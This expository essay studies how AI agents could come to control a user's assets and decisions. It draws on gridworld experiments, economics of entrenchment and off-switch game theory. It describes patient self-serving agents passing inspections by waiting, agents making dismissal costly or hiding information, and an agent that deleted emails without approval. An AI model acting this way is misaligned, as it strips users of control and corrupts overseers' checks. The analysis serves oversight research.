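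Each world is a 5×5 grid with walls, movable boxes and three characters: a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each head for a goal square by the shortest path, score a point on reaching it and then get a new goal. Boxes can block their way. Yang and colleagues trained the assistant by reinforcement learning with one of two objectives, neither of which gives any weight to the bystander. Under *empowerment maximisation*, the assistant acts to increase the user's empowerment without information about the user's goal. Under *goal inference*, it infers the user's goal and acts to help the user reach it.

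To see what the assistant did to the bystander, they added up the bystander's empowerment over an episode, giving slightly less weight to later steps. They then compared the total with the same total when the assistant acted at random:

disempowerment = bystander's total with a random assistant − bystander's total with the trained assistant

A positive result means the trained assistant disempowered the bystander. The experiment tested both objectives on 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability. The figures are the percentages of layouts in which the bystander lost influence, with standard errors of 2 to 5 percentage points.

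| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43 | 49 |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box on the grid | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27 | 96 |

The choice of objective made no statistically significant difference with the two weaker assistants, but it mattered a great deal with the two stronger ones, especially when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest an explanation. Under goal inference, the bystander's movements may get in the way of the user's progress, and freezing the bystander prevents this. Under empowerment maximisation, the assistant already assumes that the bystander moves at random when it estimates the user's future options, so it gains less by stopping the bystander.

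Greater ability did not always raise the rate. Under empowerment maximisation, it fell from 56 to 31 percent when the assistant could move any box instead of only those beside it, probably because the assistant had more ways to help the user and less need to use one that hurt the bystander.

The harm took several forms. One assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up on the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. In one layout the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box that would have freed them because the user had no reason to go there. A check on what the assistant had acquired would have missed this last case, because the assistant took nothing and blocked nobody.

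Yang and colleagues also prove that a bystander must lose empowerment under a certain condition. An action is a *trade-off* if it raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ, compared with the random assistant. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant chooses such actions, added up over the states it visits, and let ε be the most the bystander could gain from everything else it does differently. If ηδ is greater than ε, the bystander ends up with less empowerment. For instance, ten extra trade-offs that each lower the bystander's empowerment by 0.2 outweigh other gains of 1.5. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it shows that the loss comes from the assistant's choices, so a layout with many opportunities to help the user at the bystander's expense is harmless if the assistant doesn't take them.

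The two assistants in the table's last row show what the who-benefits test misses. Both exist only to help the user, and neither keeps anything for itself. Across the same 100 layouts, one disempowered the bystander in 27 and the other in 96.

An obvious remedy is to train the assistant to benefit both people. In a preliminary experiment on a separate set of 110 layouts, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Across the 106, however, the user reached significantly fewer goals and the bystander significantly more. The sum gave both people equal weight, and no experiment can determine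 whether that is right for an assistant that one of them has hired. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what actions each could take.

The percentages do not estimate how often real assistants harm strangers. On a 5×5 grid, three characters are constantly in each other's way, and the layout generator is designed to start the user in a spot with few exits and put boxes beside it. The bystander follows a fixed plan and never learns to avoid the assistant or complains. The measure covers only the next three steps. The random assistant is also an odd baseline, because it sometimes clears the bystander's path by accident and sometimes blocks it. Someone deciding whether to use an assistant would want to know how things would go without one. The difference between objectives is more informative than the rates, because both were tested on the same layouts.

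### What a pass proves

The value of a pass depends on which kinds of agent would have failed. For an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there are four kinds. Faithful agents serve the user and leave decisions to them. Paternalistic agents also serve the user but take control. Openly self-serving agents help themselves as soon as they can. *Patient* self-serving agents have the same aims but behave like faithful ones until taking something is safe or the prize is large enough. Out of 10,000 agents:

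| Kind of agent | Share before the test | Chance of passing | Number that pass | Share after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 80% | 98% | 7,840 | 83.9% |
| Paternalistic | 10% | 98% | 980 | 10.5% |
| Self-serving but patient | 5% | 95% | 475 | 5.1% |
| Openly self-serving | 5% | 10% | 50 | 0.5% |

The last column shows each number of passes divided by the total, 9,345. Openly self-serving agents fall from 1 in 20 of all agents to about 1 in 190 of those that pass, which helps the user. But the other shares barely change. Paternalistic and patient agents are slightly more common among the agents that pass, because removing openly self-serving agents leaves a smaller group.

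The user would learn much more from a failure. Of the 655 agents that fail, 450 (about 69 percent) are openly self-serving, compared with 5 percent of all agents before the test. Another 160 are faithful agents that failed by mistake, so if the user dismissed every agent that failed, about a quarter of those dismissed would be faithful.

Repeating the test would not solve the problem. After the hundredth pass there would still be eight faithful agents for every paternalistic one. Each pass multiplies the odds that an agent is patient rather than faithful by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. Halving those odds would take 23 passes if the results were independent. They probably would not be, since an agent that knows how to pass once can do so again.

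A self-serving agent can gain more by waiting, even when waiting is risky. Suppose it could take Ana's reserve of 12,000 today, or wait until she trusts it with all 100,000 of her savings. If it cares only about the expected amount, waiting is better as long as the chance that she dismisses it first is below 88 percent, since 12 percent of 100,000 is 12,000. While it waits, it has a strong reason to keep good records and leave the money in her name.

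The 5 percent figure for patient agents is not based on any measurement, and the evidence on whether current agents could behave this way is indirect. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied in early 2026 could schedule their own future work and leave themselves to-do lists, but they rarely did, and usually asked their human operators for instructions instead. Faulty scheduling software may have been partly responsible. OpenAI's test agents showed more continuity. According to Axios, they left messages for later agents in the company's systems, and when staff unknowingly wiped the message board, the agents had another one running within two days. Such continuity would help a patient agent, but these agents exploited the systems as they went instead of holding back.

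The four kinds also leave out an agent that steers its user towards the provider's partners, like the one that chose Ana's insurance. Such an agent would pass almost as often as a faithful one if the inspector compared the user's new bill with the old one.

The 10 percent chance that an openly self-serving agent passes the test may also be too low, because assets are often put in the user's name almost automatically. An agent usually works with credentials that its user has shared, so, as Genasci Smith and colleagues observe, it appears to a bank or shop to *be* the user. When it opens a savings account, the account is in the user's name whatever the agent's aim, since no bank would open one for a piece of software. The user learns more from finding an asset in their name when the agent could have held it itself. The agents in Shapira and colleagues' study had their own email accounts, for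 example, and a cryptocurrency wallet needs no registered owner.

If automatic title and a lenient view of benefit raised openly self-serving agents' chance of passing from 10 to 60 percent, these agents would make up 3.1 percent of those that passed, compared with 5 percent of all agents before the test.

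## Who controls assets that are in the principal's name?

Ana's name on an account is little evidence that she decides what happens to the money in it. Shareholders have long been in a similar position, because they own the company but its managers make most of the decisions. Economists have explained this in two ways that also apply to Ana. An owner may stop checking what she approves, or dismissing the manager may become too expensive.

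### The right to decide and the ability to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal and an agent must choose among several projects that look identical at first. At least one project would be very bad for each of them, so neither would pick at random. Both investigate. With probability E, the principal learns what every project is worth, and otherwise she learns nothing. The same is true of the agent, with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent is informed, it proposes its favourite and she accepts, because the proposal is better for her on average than doing nothing and much safer than a guess.

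The agent's proposal therefore determines the outcome with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose Ana's agent brings her 100 questions about insurance, savings and suppliers, with E at 0.2 and e at 0.9. On average, she decides 20 of them on her own judgment and the agent's proposals determine 72 (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72). Nothing happens in the other 8, because neither of them knows enough. The agent has no right to decide any of these questions, and Ana could overrule it on all 72.

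Relying on the agent also lowers E. Let B be the value to Ana of her own favourite option and αB the value she can expect from the agent's favourite, so that α is close to 1 when their aims mostly agree. She gets B if she is informed and αeB on average if she isn't, because the agent has a proposal only with probability e. Her gain from being informed is therefore (1 − αe)B, and she will investigate only until the burden of a little more effort equals that gain. She has less reason to investigate when the agent is more capable, which raises e, or has aims closer to hers, which raises α.

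The effect can be large. Suppose α is 0.9 and the burden of investigating rises in a way that leads Ana to choose E = 1 − αe. With an agent that is informed half the time, E is 0.55 and the agent's proposals decide 22.5 percent of questions. If she switches to an agent that is informed 90 percent of the time, E falls to 0.19 and the agent's share rises to 73 percent. If she had kept checking as much as before, the share would have risen to only 40.5 percent, so nearly two-thirds of the increase comes from her checking less.

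This can happen without Ana being lazy or the agent deceiving her. A paternalistic agent may gain more real authority than a self-serving one, because it agrees with her about almost everything, which gives her less reason to check.

Some experimental evidence fits the model. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with help from AI. According to a summary by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, recruiters with lower-quality AI were less likely to automatically select the candidate it recommended.

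Workload and urgency have a similar effect. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal with many subordinates has less attention for each, and one who faces a deadline makes only a cursory check. If an agent shows Ana a renewal offer the evening before her insurance lapses, it has largely chosen her insurance for her. The workload problem will grow if people use several agents at once. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats it as crucial to establish how many agents a person can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue.

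An agent can also gain real authority by choosing which options to show the user. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI systems that advise managers, and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. If Ana's agent shows her three savings accounts, all with notice periods, she can choose freely among them but will get a notice period whichever she picks.

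A company can benefit from giving up some control, because a human agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate and take initiative. This benefit may not carry over to an AI agent, which could research Ana's insurance just as thoroughly whether or not she follows its advice. With AI, the human may be the one who needs a reason to make an effort. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model a principal who must give a decision either to a person or to an AI system. If the principal wants the person to keep learning about the options, it can be better to let the person decide, even though the AI's choices would be closer to what the principal wants.

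### Assets worth more under one manager

An owner who has stopped checking on a manager can start again, or sack the manager, as long as that costs little. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, explain how managers raise that cost. A manager has an incentive to put the company's money into *manager-specific investments*, which are worth more under that manager than under the best replacement, even when the owners would gain more from another use. In one example, the best available railway executive spends spare cash on upgrading the railway instead of paying dividends. The shareholders then have more money in something he runs better than anyone else, so he can demand higher pay or more freedom.

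Such a manager will invest more than is good for the owners. Suppose 100 spent on the railway brings in 100 under the present manager but 60 under a replacement. The owners break even, while the manager's advantage over the replacement grows by 40. The next 100 brings in only 95, or 57 under the replacement. Now the owners lose 5, but the manager's advantage grows by another 38. A manager who owns few shares bears little of the loss and keeps investing. The investment entrenches the manager only if it is hard to undo. Hiring extra workers is a poor way to become entrenched, because a replacement can fire them. A specialised plant works well because a replacement could sell it only at a large loss.

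Shleifer and Vishny leave open whether managers want wealth, fame or perks, since being costly to replace helps them get any of these. So their model can also apply to an agent that wants nothing for itself. Being costly to replace would still give the agent more latitude, because its user would accept decisions she would otherwise have reversed.

Suppose Ana's 100,000 has been earning 4 percent a year, no matter who manages it. At the start of a year, the agent moves the money into short-term loans in her name. The loans earn 7 percent if the agent keeps selecting borrowers and collecting payments, but 1 percent if it doesn't. Closing the arrangement at the end of the year costs 4,000.

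| Ana's savings at the end of the year | Old account | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| If she keeps the agent | 104,000 | 107,000 |
| If she dismisses the agent and moves her money out | 104,000 | 97,000 |
| Cost of dismissal | 0 | 10,000 |

The arrangement still passes on all three marks. Ana earns 3,000 more than before, her name is on every loan, and the agent will hand over the portfolio on the day she asks. But dismissing the agent, which used to cost nothing, now costs her 6,000 in lost interest and 4,000 in charges. She could avoid the charges by leaving the money where it is, but it would keep earning 1 percent.

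Aghion and Tirole's analysis of decisions that are costly to reverse helps explain what the agent gains. In their analysis, the agent acts without prior approval, and the principal can undo the decision afterwards at some cost. The principal does so only if the decision is bad enough to justify that cost. If Ana's only remedy against a refusal is to dismiss the agent, she will put up with any refusal that costs her less than 10,000. Suppose lending 40,000 to her brother is worth a net 6,000 to her. When her money was in the old account, she would have dismissed an agent that refused to make the transfer. Now she would keep the agent, and her brother would not get the loan.

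As with lock-in to a provider, an inspector would notice this change only by asking how much it would cost Ana to dismiss the agent. The figure has to be current, because an inspection the day before the agent moved the money would have found a cost of zero. Ana also has to learn the figure from someone other than the agent, because her decision depends on what she *expects* dismissal to cost. An agent that exaggerated the figure would gain the same latitude without moving any money.

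### How an AI agent becomes hard to replace

An AI agent can make itself harder to dismiss without touching the user's investments, most simply by holding the user's credentials. An agent that knows Ana's bank password and controls the email address for resetting it can lock her out, even by accident. It is safer for the bank to give the agent a limited permission that Ana can cancel. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets an application use an account in limited ways without learning the password. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, now includes authorisation based on OAuth but leaves it optional, so developers apply it unevenly.

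Clear instructions are a poor substitute for limits on access. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a security researcher at Meta who told her OpenClaw agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval. She said it deleted emails without waiting.

Records can have the same effect as credentials. Shleifer and Vishny mention a secretary who uses the employer's resources to become irreplaceable, by keeping files that nobody else can easily figure out. An AI agent might do this unintentionally, for instance by keeping its notes on Ana's bills in a format that only its provider's software can read.

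Aghion and Tirole's model suggests a motive for an agent to withhold information from its principal, since she may overrule the agent once she is informed. If the agent is informed 90 percent of the time, it gains from informing her only if it values her favourite option more than 90 percent as much as its own. However, both papers are about people, and neither is evidence that AI agents hide information for this reason.

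Relationships with suppliers are harder to hand over than records. Shleifer and Vishny distinguish explicit contracts, which bind the company whoever runs it, from implicit ones, which depend on trust in a particular manager. Their example is Steven Spielberg's threat to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, the chief executive, left. If Ana's internet discount is in a written contract, she keeps it after dismissing the agent. If the supplier gives it informally, perhaps because it hopes the agent's provider will send more customers, she may lose it.

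Ana's skills also affect how dependent she is. Before she had an agent, she knew roughly what electricity should cost and how to dispute a bill. If she forgets, she will be worse at checking the agent and managing without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes a similar problem in public administration, where lost capability and sunk costs make it harder to take back authority delegated to AI once it has replaced human expertise.

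Short experiments support part of this. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, and 191 of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that would supply answers on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups the same three problems to solve alone. The people who had used AI did worse and gave up more readily. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles also did worse after losing it. This is weaker evidence that the help caused the difference, because participants chose whether to ask for it. They also found that results with AI led to overestimates of how well people would do alone. If Ana judges her own ability by how smoothly her finances run with the agent, she may underestimate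 how hard it would be to manage them after dismissing it.

Evidence of lasting skill loss is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence. It followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change and 22.4 percent in the three months after. Because the study only compared these two periods, something else may have caused the decline. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients differed between the periods and that the number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

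How the AI helps may also matter. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in school mathematics in which unrestricted AI help reduced students' later performance, while a tutor designed to support their learning largely avoided this harm.

Ana could lose track of which suppliers she has, what they agreed to and when her contracts end, though she is unlikely to forget how to pay a bill. She could recover most of these details from good records in an afternoon, so forgetting them matters most when the agent's records are unreadable too.

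Control can also shift through many defaults, each too small to be worth checking. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the value of investigating is proportional to what is at stake. Ana would study a proposal to move 40,000, but she might approve forty transfers of 1,000 without checking them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the AI company's programming agent rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented for approval, but only 3 percent of its requests to take individual actions. About 62 percent of users had turned off the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands.

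Most of these requests were probably harmless, so a low rejection rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request was for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6 percent of the time. Early in a session they stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests only about 5 percent. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the results to support replacing the requests with an automated check. Both are reasons for some caution about the exact rates. The testers' low stakes are less likely to explain the decline during sessions, since those stakes didn't change.

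Fewer approvals need not mean less control, though. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer steps but interrupt more often when something seems unusual. Interrupting works for sudden problems, but it would not protect Ana from a series of ordinary-looking transfers that gradually move all her savings into accounts with long notice periods for withdrawals.

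### Measuring effective control

Agency law offers a starting point for measuring control. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* notes that a principal's right of control presupposes that the principal can still assess the agent's performance, give it instructions and end the relationship. For assets, this suggests asking whether the user can see what the agent holds and does, redirect or withdraw the assets, and replace the agent. The answers should include how long each step takes and what the user would lose by doing it without the agent's help.

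| Without the agent's help, can Ana: | Old account | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| See what she has? | Yes, at once | The balance at once, but not which borrowers are in trouble |
| Redirect it? | Yes, the same day | Only as loans are repaid |
| Withdraw it? | Yes, the same day, at no loss | At the end of the year, for 4,000 |
| Replace the agent? | Yes, the same day, at no loss | The same day, but with 6,000 less interest |

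A ward under guardianship might be able to see everything and do none of the rest.

It matters when Ana can withdraw the money, because opportunities expire. If her brother has to sign his lease next month, money she can't withdraw until December won't help him.

The condition about the agent's help matters because a paternalistic agent cooperates until the user wants something it considers unwise. Ana could ask for 500 every month and get it without learning what would happen if she asked for 40,000. She would learn more by suspending the agent's access for a weekend, then paying a bill and moving some money herself.

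*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) applies a similar standard to approvals. An approval is substantive only if the person giving it can inspect the relevant evidence, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation. Explanations and confidence scores alone are not enough. Ana's approval of the loans would fall short if she saw the 7 percent return but could not find out about the closing charge.

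Aghion and Tirole suggest some indirect measures of real authority. One is how often the principal overrules the agent, corrected for proposals the agent never makes because it expects a refusal. This is hard to interpret in Ana's case, since she might never overrule her agent either because she agrees with it or because she has stopped checking its decisions. Another measure is whom outsiders try to win over. If the electricity company sends its best offers to the agent and never to Ana, its sales staff have probably learned that the agent makes the decisions.

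### Dependence on a good specialist

Ana would also lose something by dismissing a good accountant, and few people would conclude that the accountant had taken over her affairs. Kolt quotes a standard legal account of this exchange, in which the principal gets a specialist's service and time for other things but becomes vulnerable to abuse of discretion that is hard to observe. Shleifer and Vishny concede that most investments that build on a manager's strengths are probably good for the owners, even though they also entrench the manager. The fact that a principal would lose something by dismissing an agent can't be a warning sign in itself, because it is true of any agent worth having.

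It is more useful to compare the user's position after dismissal with her position before she relied on the agent. If Ana's agent had only been good at finding better rates, she could dismiss it and go back to 104,000, losing the 3,000 its skill had earned her. Anyone who dismisses a skilled specialist can expect that kind of loss. But the other 7,000 that dismissal costs her leaves her worse off than if the agent had never managed her savings.

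Even a loss of this second kind can be innocent. A homeowner who fires a roofer halfway through the job is worse off than before the work started, and even an honest roofer can't prevent that, because replacing a roof always involves a half-finished stage. But the homeowner could see the risk and agreed to it while backing out was still free. Ana's agent moved her money without asking, and she may have had alternatives. If an account that anyone could manage paid 6.5 percent, the move earned her an extra 500 a year but meant that dismissing the agent would cost her 10,000.

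Ana might still have accepted the loans if the agent had explained the terms. Compared with the old account, she gains 3,000 if she keeps the agent for the year and loses 7,000 if she leaves. Financially, the arrangement is worthwhile only if the chance that she will want to leave is below 30 percent. The agent may be better than Ana at forecasting interest, but it never asked her how likely she was to want her savings for something else.

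## Why would an agent that cares about the user take control of the user's affairs?

An agent that wants its user, Ana, to do well has a reason to ask her before it acts, because she may know something it doesn't. But she may also give the wrong answer, which is a reason not to ask. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when an agent should leave the decision to its user.

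### One decision

In their model, a robot considers an action whose value to a human is U. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce its plan and wait while the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot's only aim is to make U as large as possible. The human knows U, but the robot has only a range of guesses. Acting at once stands for any way of bypassing the human, such as Ana's agent moving her savings without telling her.

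Let π(U) be the chance that the human permits an action of value U. The robot's gain from deferring is then

gain = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the robot's guesses. The first term is the average value if the human decides, since a refused action is worth 0. The second is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is better.

Suppose Ana's agent is considering a change to her savings. It estimates a 90 percent chance that the change is worth +10 to her and a 10 percent chance that it is worth −20. Making the change without asking her is worth 7 on average (9 − 2). If Ana never errs, she allows the change when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 9 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a person who never errs, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could be good or bad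 for that person.

That changes if Ana makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer 30 percent of the time, whether the change is good or bad, deferring is worth only 5.7 (6.3 from good changes she permits, minus 0.6 from bad ones she lets through), so the agent acts alone. Acting alone is better whenever her error rate is above 2/11, or about 18 percent. At 30 percent, deferring is worse because her veto blocks 2.7 of benefit on average and prevents only 1.4 of harm.

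This reasoning depends on the agent's estimate that harm has a 10 percent chance. If the true chance is 40 percent, acting alone loses 2 on average, while deferring to Ana gains 1.8, even with her 30 percent error rate. The agent would still act alone, because it expects to gain 7. A much smaller misjudgment would also make acting alone the wrong choice, since deferring is better once the true chance of harm exceeds 3/17, or about 18 percent. The agent's case for taking control therefore depends largely on its own accuracy, which the calculation does not test.

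Whether the agent asks Ana also depends on how it thinks she errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a *noisily rational* person, who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. Such a person permits a change worth U to her with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more erratic choices. With β at 10, Ana would permit the good change 73 percent of the time and the bad one 12 percent of the time. Deferring would be worth 6.3, so the agent would act alone. With β at 5, deferring would be worth 7.9 and the agent would ask. An agent that had seen only a few months of Ana's decisions would find it hard to tell which value of β fits her.

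Sometimes bypassing the human is clearly right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the same formula applies to adults. If the agent believes Ana is unreliable about money and is confident in its own judgment, it has the same reason to bypass her.

### Why deference fades

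An agent defers because it is unsure what would be good for the user. As it learns more about her, it sees less need to ask. The table uses the same values, +10 and −20, and changes only the agent's estimate of the chance of harm.

| Chance of harm, as the agent sees it | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring to a user who never errs | Highest error rate at which the agent still defers |
|---|---|---|---|
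| 20% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In the last row, the agent is certain of the user's preferences and will tolerate no mistakes from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any agent with that certainty, and comment that if it expects her to choose badly, it should "take steps to prevent that suboptimality". The agent's certainty has this effect even if it is unjustified.

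Designers can't solve the problem by making an agent doubt everything, because an agent that is too uncertain is little help. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same dilemma. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the interaction differently but also concludes that, with an imperfectly rational human, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

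The basic result also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this among the ways deference can fail, along with an overconfident agent and an irrational human. Ana's agent may well have other sources, since it can read her emails and bank statements. If these would reveal for certain whether the change was good for her, using them would be worth 9, compared with the 5.7 it expects from asking her and the 7 it expects from acting without further information. So the access the agent gathered to help her also gives it less reason to consult her.

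Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, raises two broader doubts: an agent might not value learning, and even one that does might not be certain to learn the user's actual preferences.

### When an agent misreads orders

In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the robot instead learns from the human's orders. In each round, the human orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or chooses another. The robot assumes that the human cares about certain features of each action, and it uses her orders to estimate how much weight she gives each one.

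Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the human does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if the human is perfectly rational. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed orders only when they were the best choice for the human. When the human was more erratic, she was harder to learn from, but the robot eventually gained more by disobeying her.

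These gains depend on the robot's model including the features that matter. When Milli and colleagues left some of them out of the model, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still outperformed the one that always obeyed.

An agent might sincerely misunderstand Ana's loan to her brother because its model has no feature for what he means to her. Suppose it compares uses of her money only by return, risk and ease of access, and assumes she wants more return, less risk and easier access. The loan is worse than a savings account on all three. No weighting of those features can make the loan her best option, so the agent can only treat her order to make it as a mistake. Under the rule that Milli and colleagues study, the agent would never carry out the order, however often she repeated it.

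Milli and colleagues propose a safeguard in which the robot obeys for an initial period and checks whether its model can account for the orders it receives. If the model can't, the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, an initial period of ten orders helped robots whose models were missing features.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a system that would pass this check and still cause harm because it treats two different actions as the same. Ana's agent might record all her transfers as "move money to savings", without distinguishing instant-access accounts from those that require 90 days' notice for withdrawals. Its model would fit her past orders perfectly. But once the agent started choosing for itself, it could pick the notice account every time, because its model doesn't distinguish between the two.

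Carey also shows that an agent's uncertainty about what the human values does not protect her if the agent considers the wrong possibilities. In his example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a gamble worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the human values. In 10 percent of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the system calculates 2 or 54 instead. It is still unsure which value applies, but both are greater than 1, so it takes the gamble whatever the human recommends. In half of those cases, or 5 percent overall, the human loses 50. That is an average loss of 2.5, which outweighs anything she could gain in the other 95 percent.

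A shutdown command doesn't help if the system decides for itself whether to obey, because the faulty system expects to lose value by stopping. Making the system obey automatically raises the human's expected result to 0.9. But the faulty system will avoid situations where she can give the command if it finds a way.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a dispute over whether ignoring a mistaken shutdown command is a feature, as Milli and colleagues suggest, or a bug, as Carey argues. The two results are compatible because Milli and colleagues' favourable theorem assumes that the robot reasons from a correct model, and Carey drops that assumption. Carey's case is more relevant to Ana, because she would most need to overrule her agent when its model of her was wrong. Even Milli and colleagues advise that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

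### Shared aims, different information

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows, which is unrealistic when an agent has read 40 insurance policies for someone who has read none. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side only part of the information. Even though the human in this game is perfectly rational and the AI assistant shares her aims exactly, the best policy can involve bypassing her.

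In the main example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant has code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, but the user doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
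|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and agree on version 2.0. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = +1. The two do best if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When asked, the user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = +1.75. The user can now infer from being asked that the code is modern, which they couldn't do if the assistant always asked.

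The simplest solution is to let the assistant describe the code. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is an optimal policy if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed. In this example, the expected payoff would then be +2. But in some games, a partial improvement, such as letting the assistant send one more kind of message, makes it defer less often.

Giving the user more information can also improve her result while leaving her fewer of the decisions. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant should always ask a user who sees only the first digit, and the expected payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, the assistant should run one of the two kinds of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3.

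The theorem about complete communication also works in reverse. If the *user* can tell the assistant everything she has observed, never deferring to her is optimal too. Either of them can make the decision, provided they have all the other's information, because only the outcome matters in the model and choosing for oneself has no value. If Ana told her agent everything relevant about her finances and plans, the agent would have no reason under this model to leave the final decision to her.

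These results apply to a single decision where asking has no downside and both sides understand the game. Ana may not know when her agent asks and when it simply acts, so she might learn nothing from being asked. However, Garber and colleagues found that better information can still reduce deference when the user ignores what the assistant's choices imply. The bypassing in their examples is not paternalism, since the assistant and the user would agree on the best action if they pooled what they knew. An agent's decision to bypass its user is therefore not proof that their aims differ.

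### Keeping information from the user

Sharing someone's aims doesn't guarantee openness either. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, studied assistants that could reduce what their users see. They say an assistant interferes when it chooses an action that leaves the user less informed than another action with otherwise identical effects would. They found three reasons why an assistant that shares its user's aims perfectly might do this.

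One reason an assistant might interfere with what the user sees is to signal something it knows but can't tell the user directly. This can be the best policy even with a user who plays perfectly. However, Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal solution in which the assistant's policy *as a whole* does not interfere, although the user might have to learn an unnatural code to follow it.

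An assistant may also hide information to learn what the user wants. For example, Ana's agent could show her two insurance policies without their prices to find out which cover she prefers. Emmons and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears if the user acts optimally or can tell the assistant her preferences.

The last reason is that the user may choose badly when she has complete information. Suppose one policy is worth 20 a year more to Ana than another but looks 100 better from the headline prices. If she is noisily rational with β at 50, she chooses the better policy about 88 percent of the time when she sees only the headline prices. When she sees the full details, the apparent gap shrinks to 20 and she chooses it only about 60 percent of the time. An agent that cares only about which policy she ends up with should hide the details.

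This is the most paternalistic of the three, and better communication probably wouldn't remove it, because it depends on what Ana does with accurate information. It also makes the agent's mistakes harder to correct, because if the agent is wrong about which policy is better, the details it hid may be the ones that would have alerted Ana.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, though less certain ones. That defence is weak in practice because Ana doesn't know what her agent leaves out, so she can't allow for it.

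### From single overrides to lasting control

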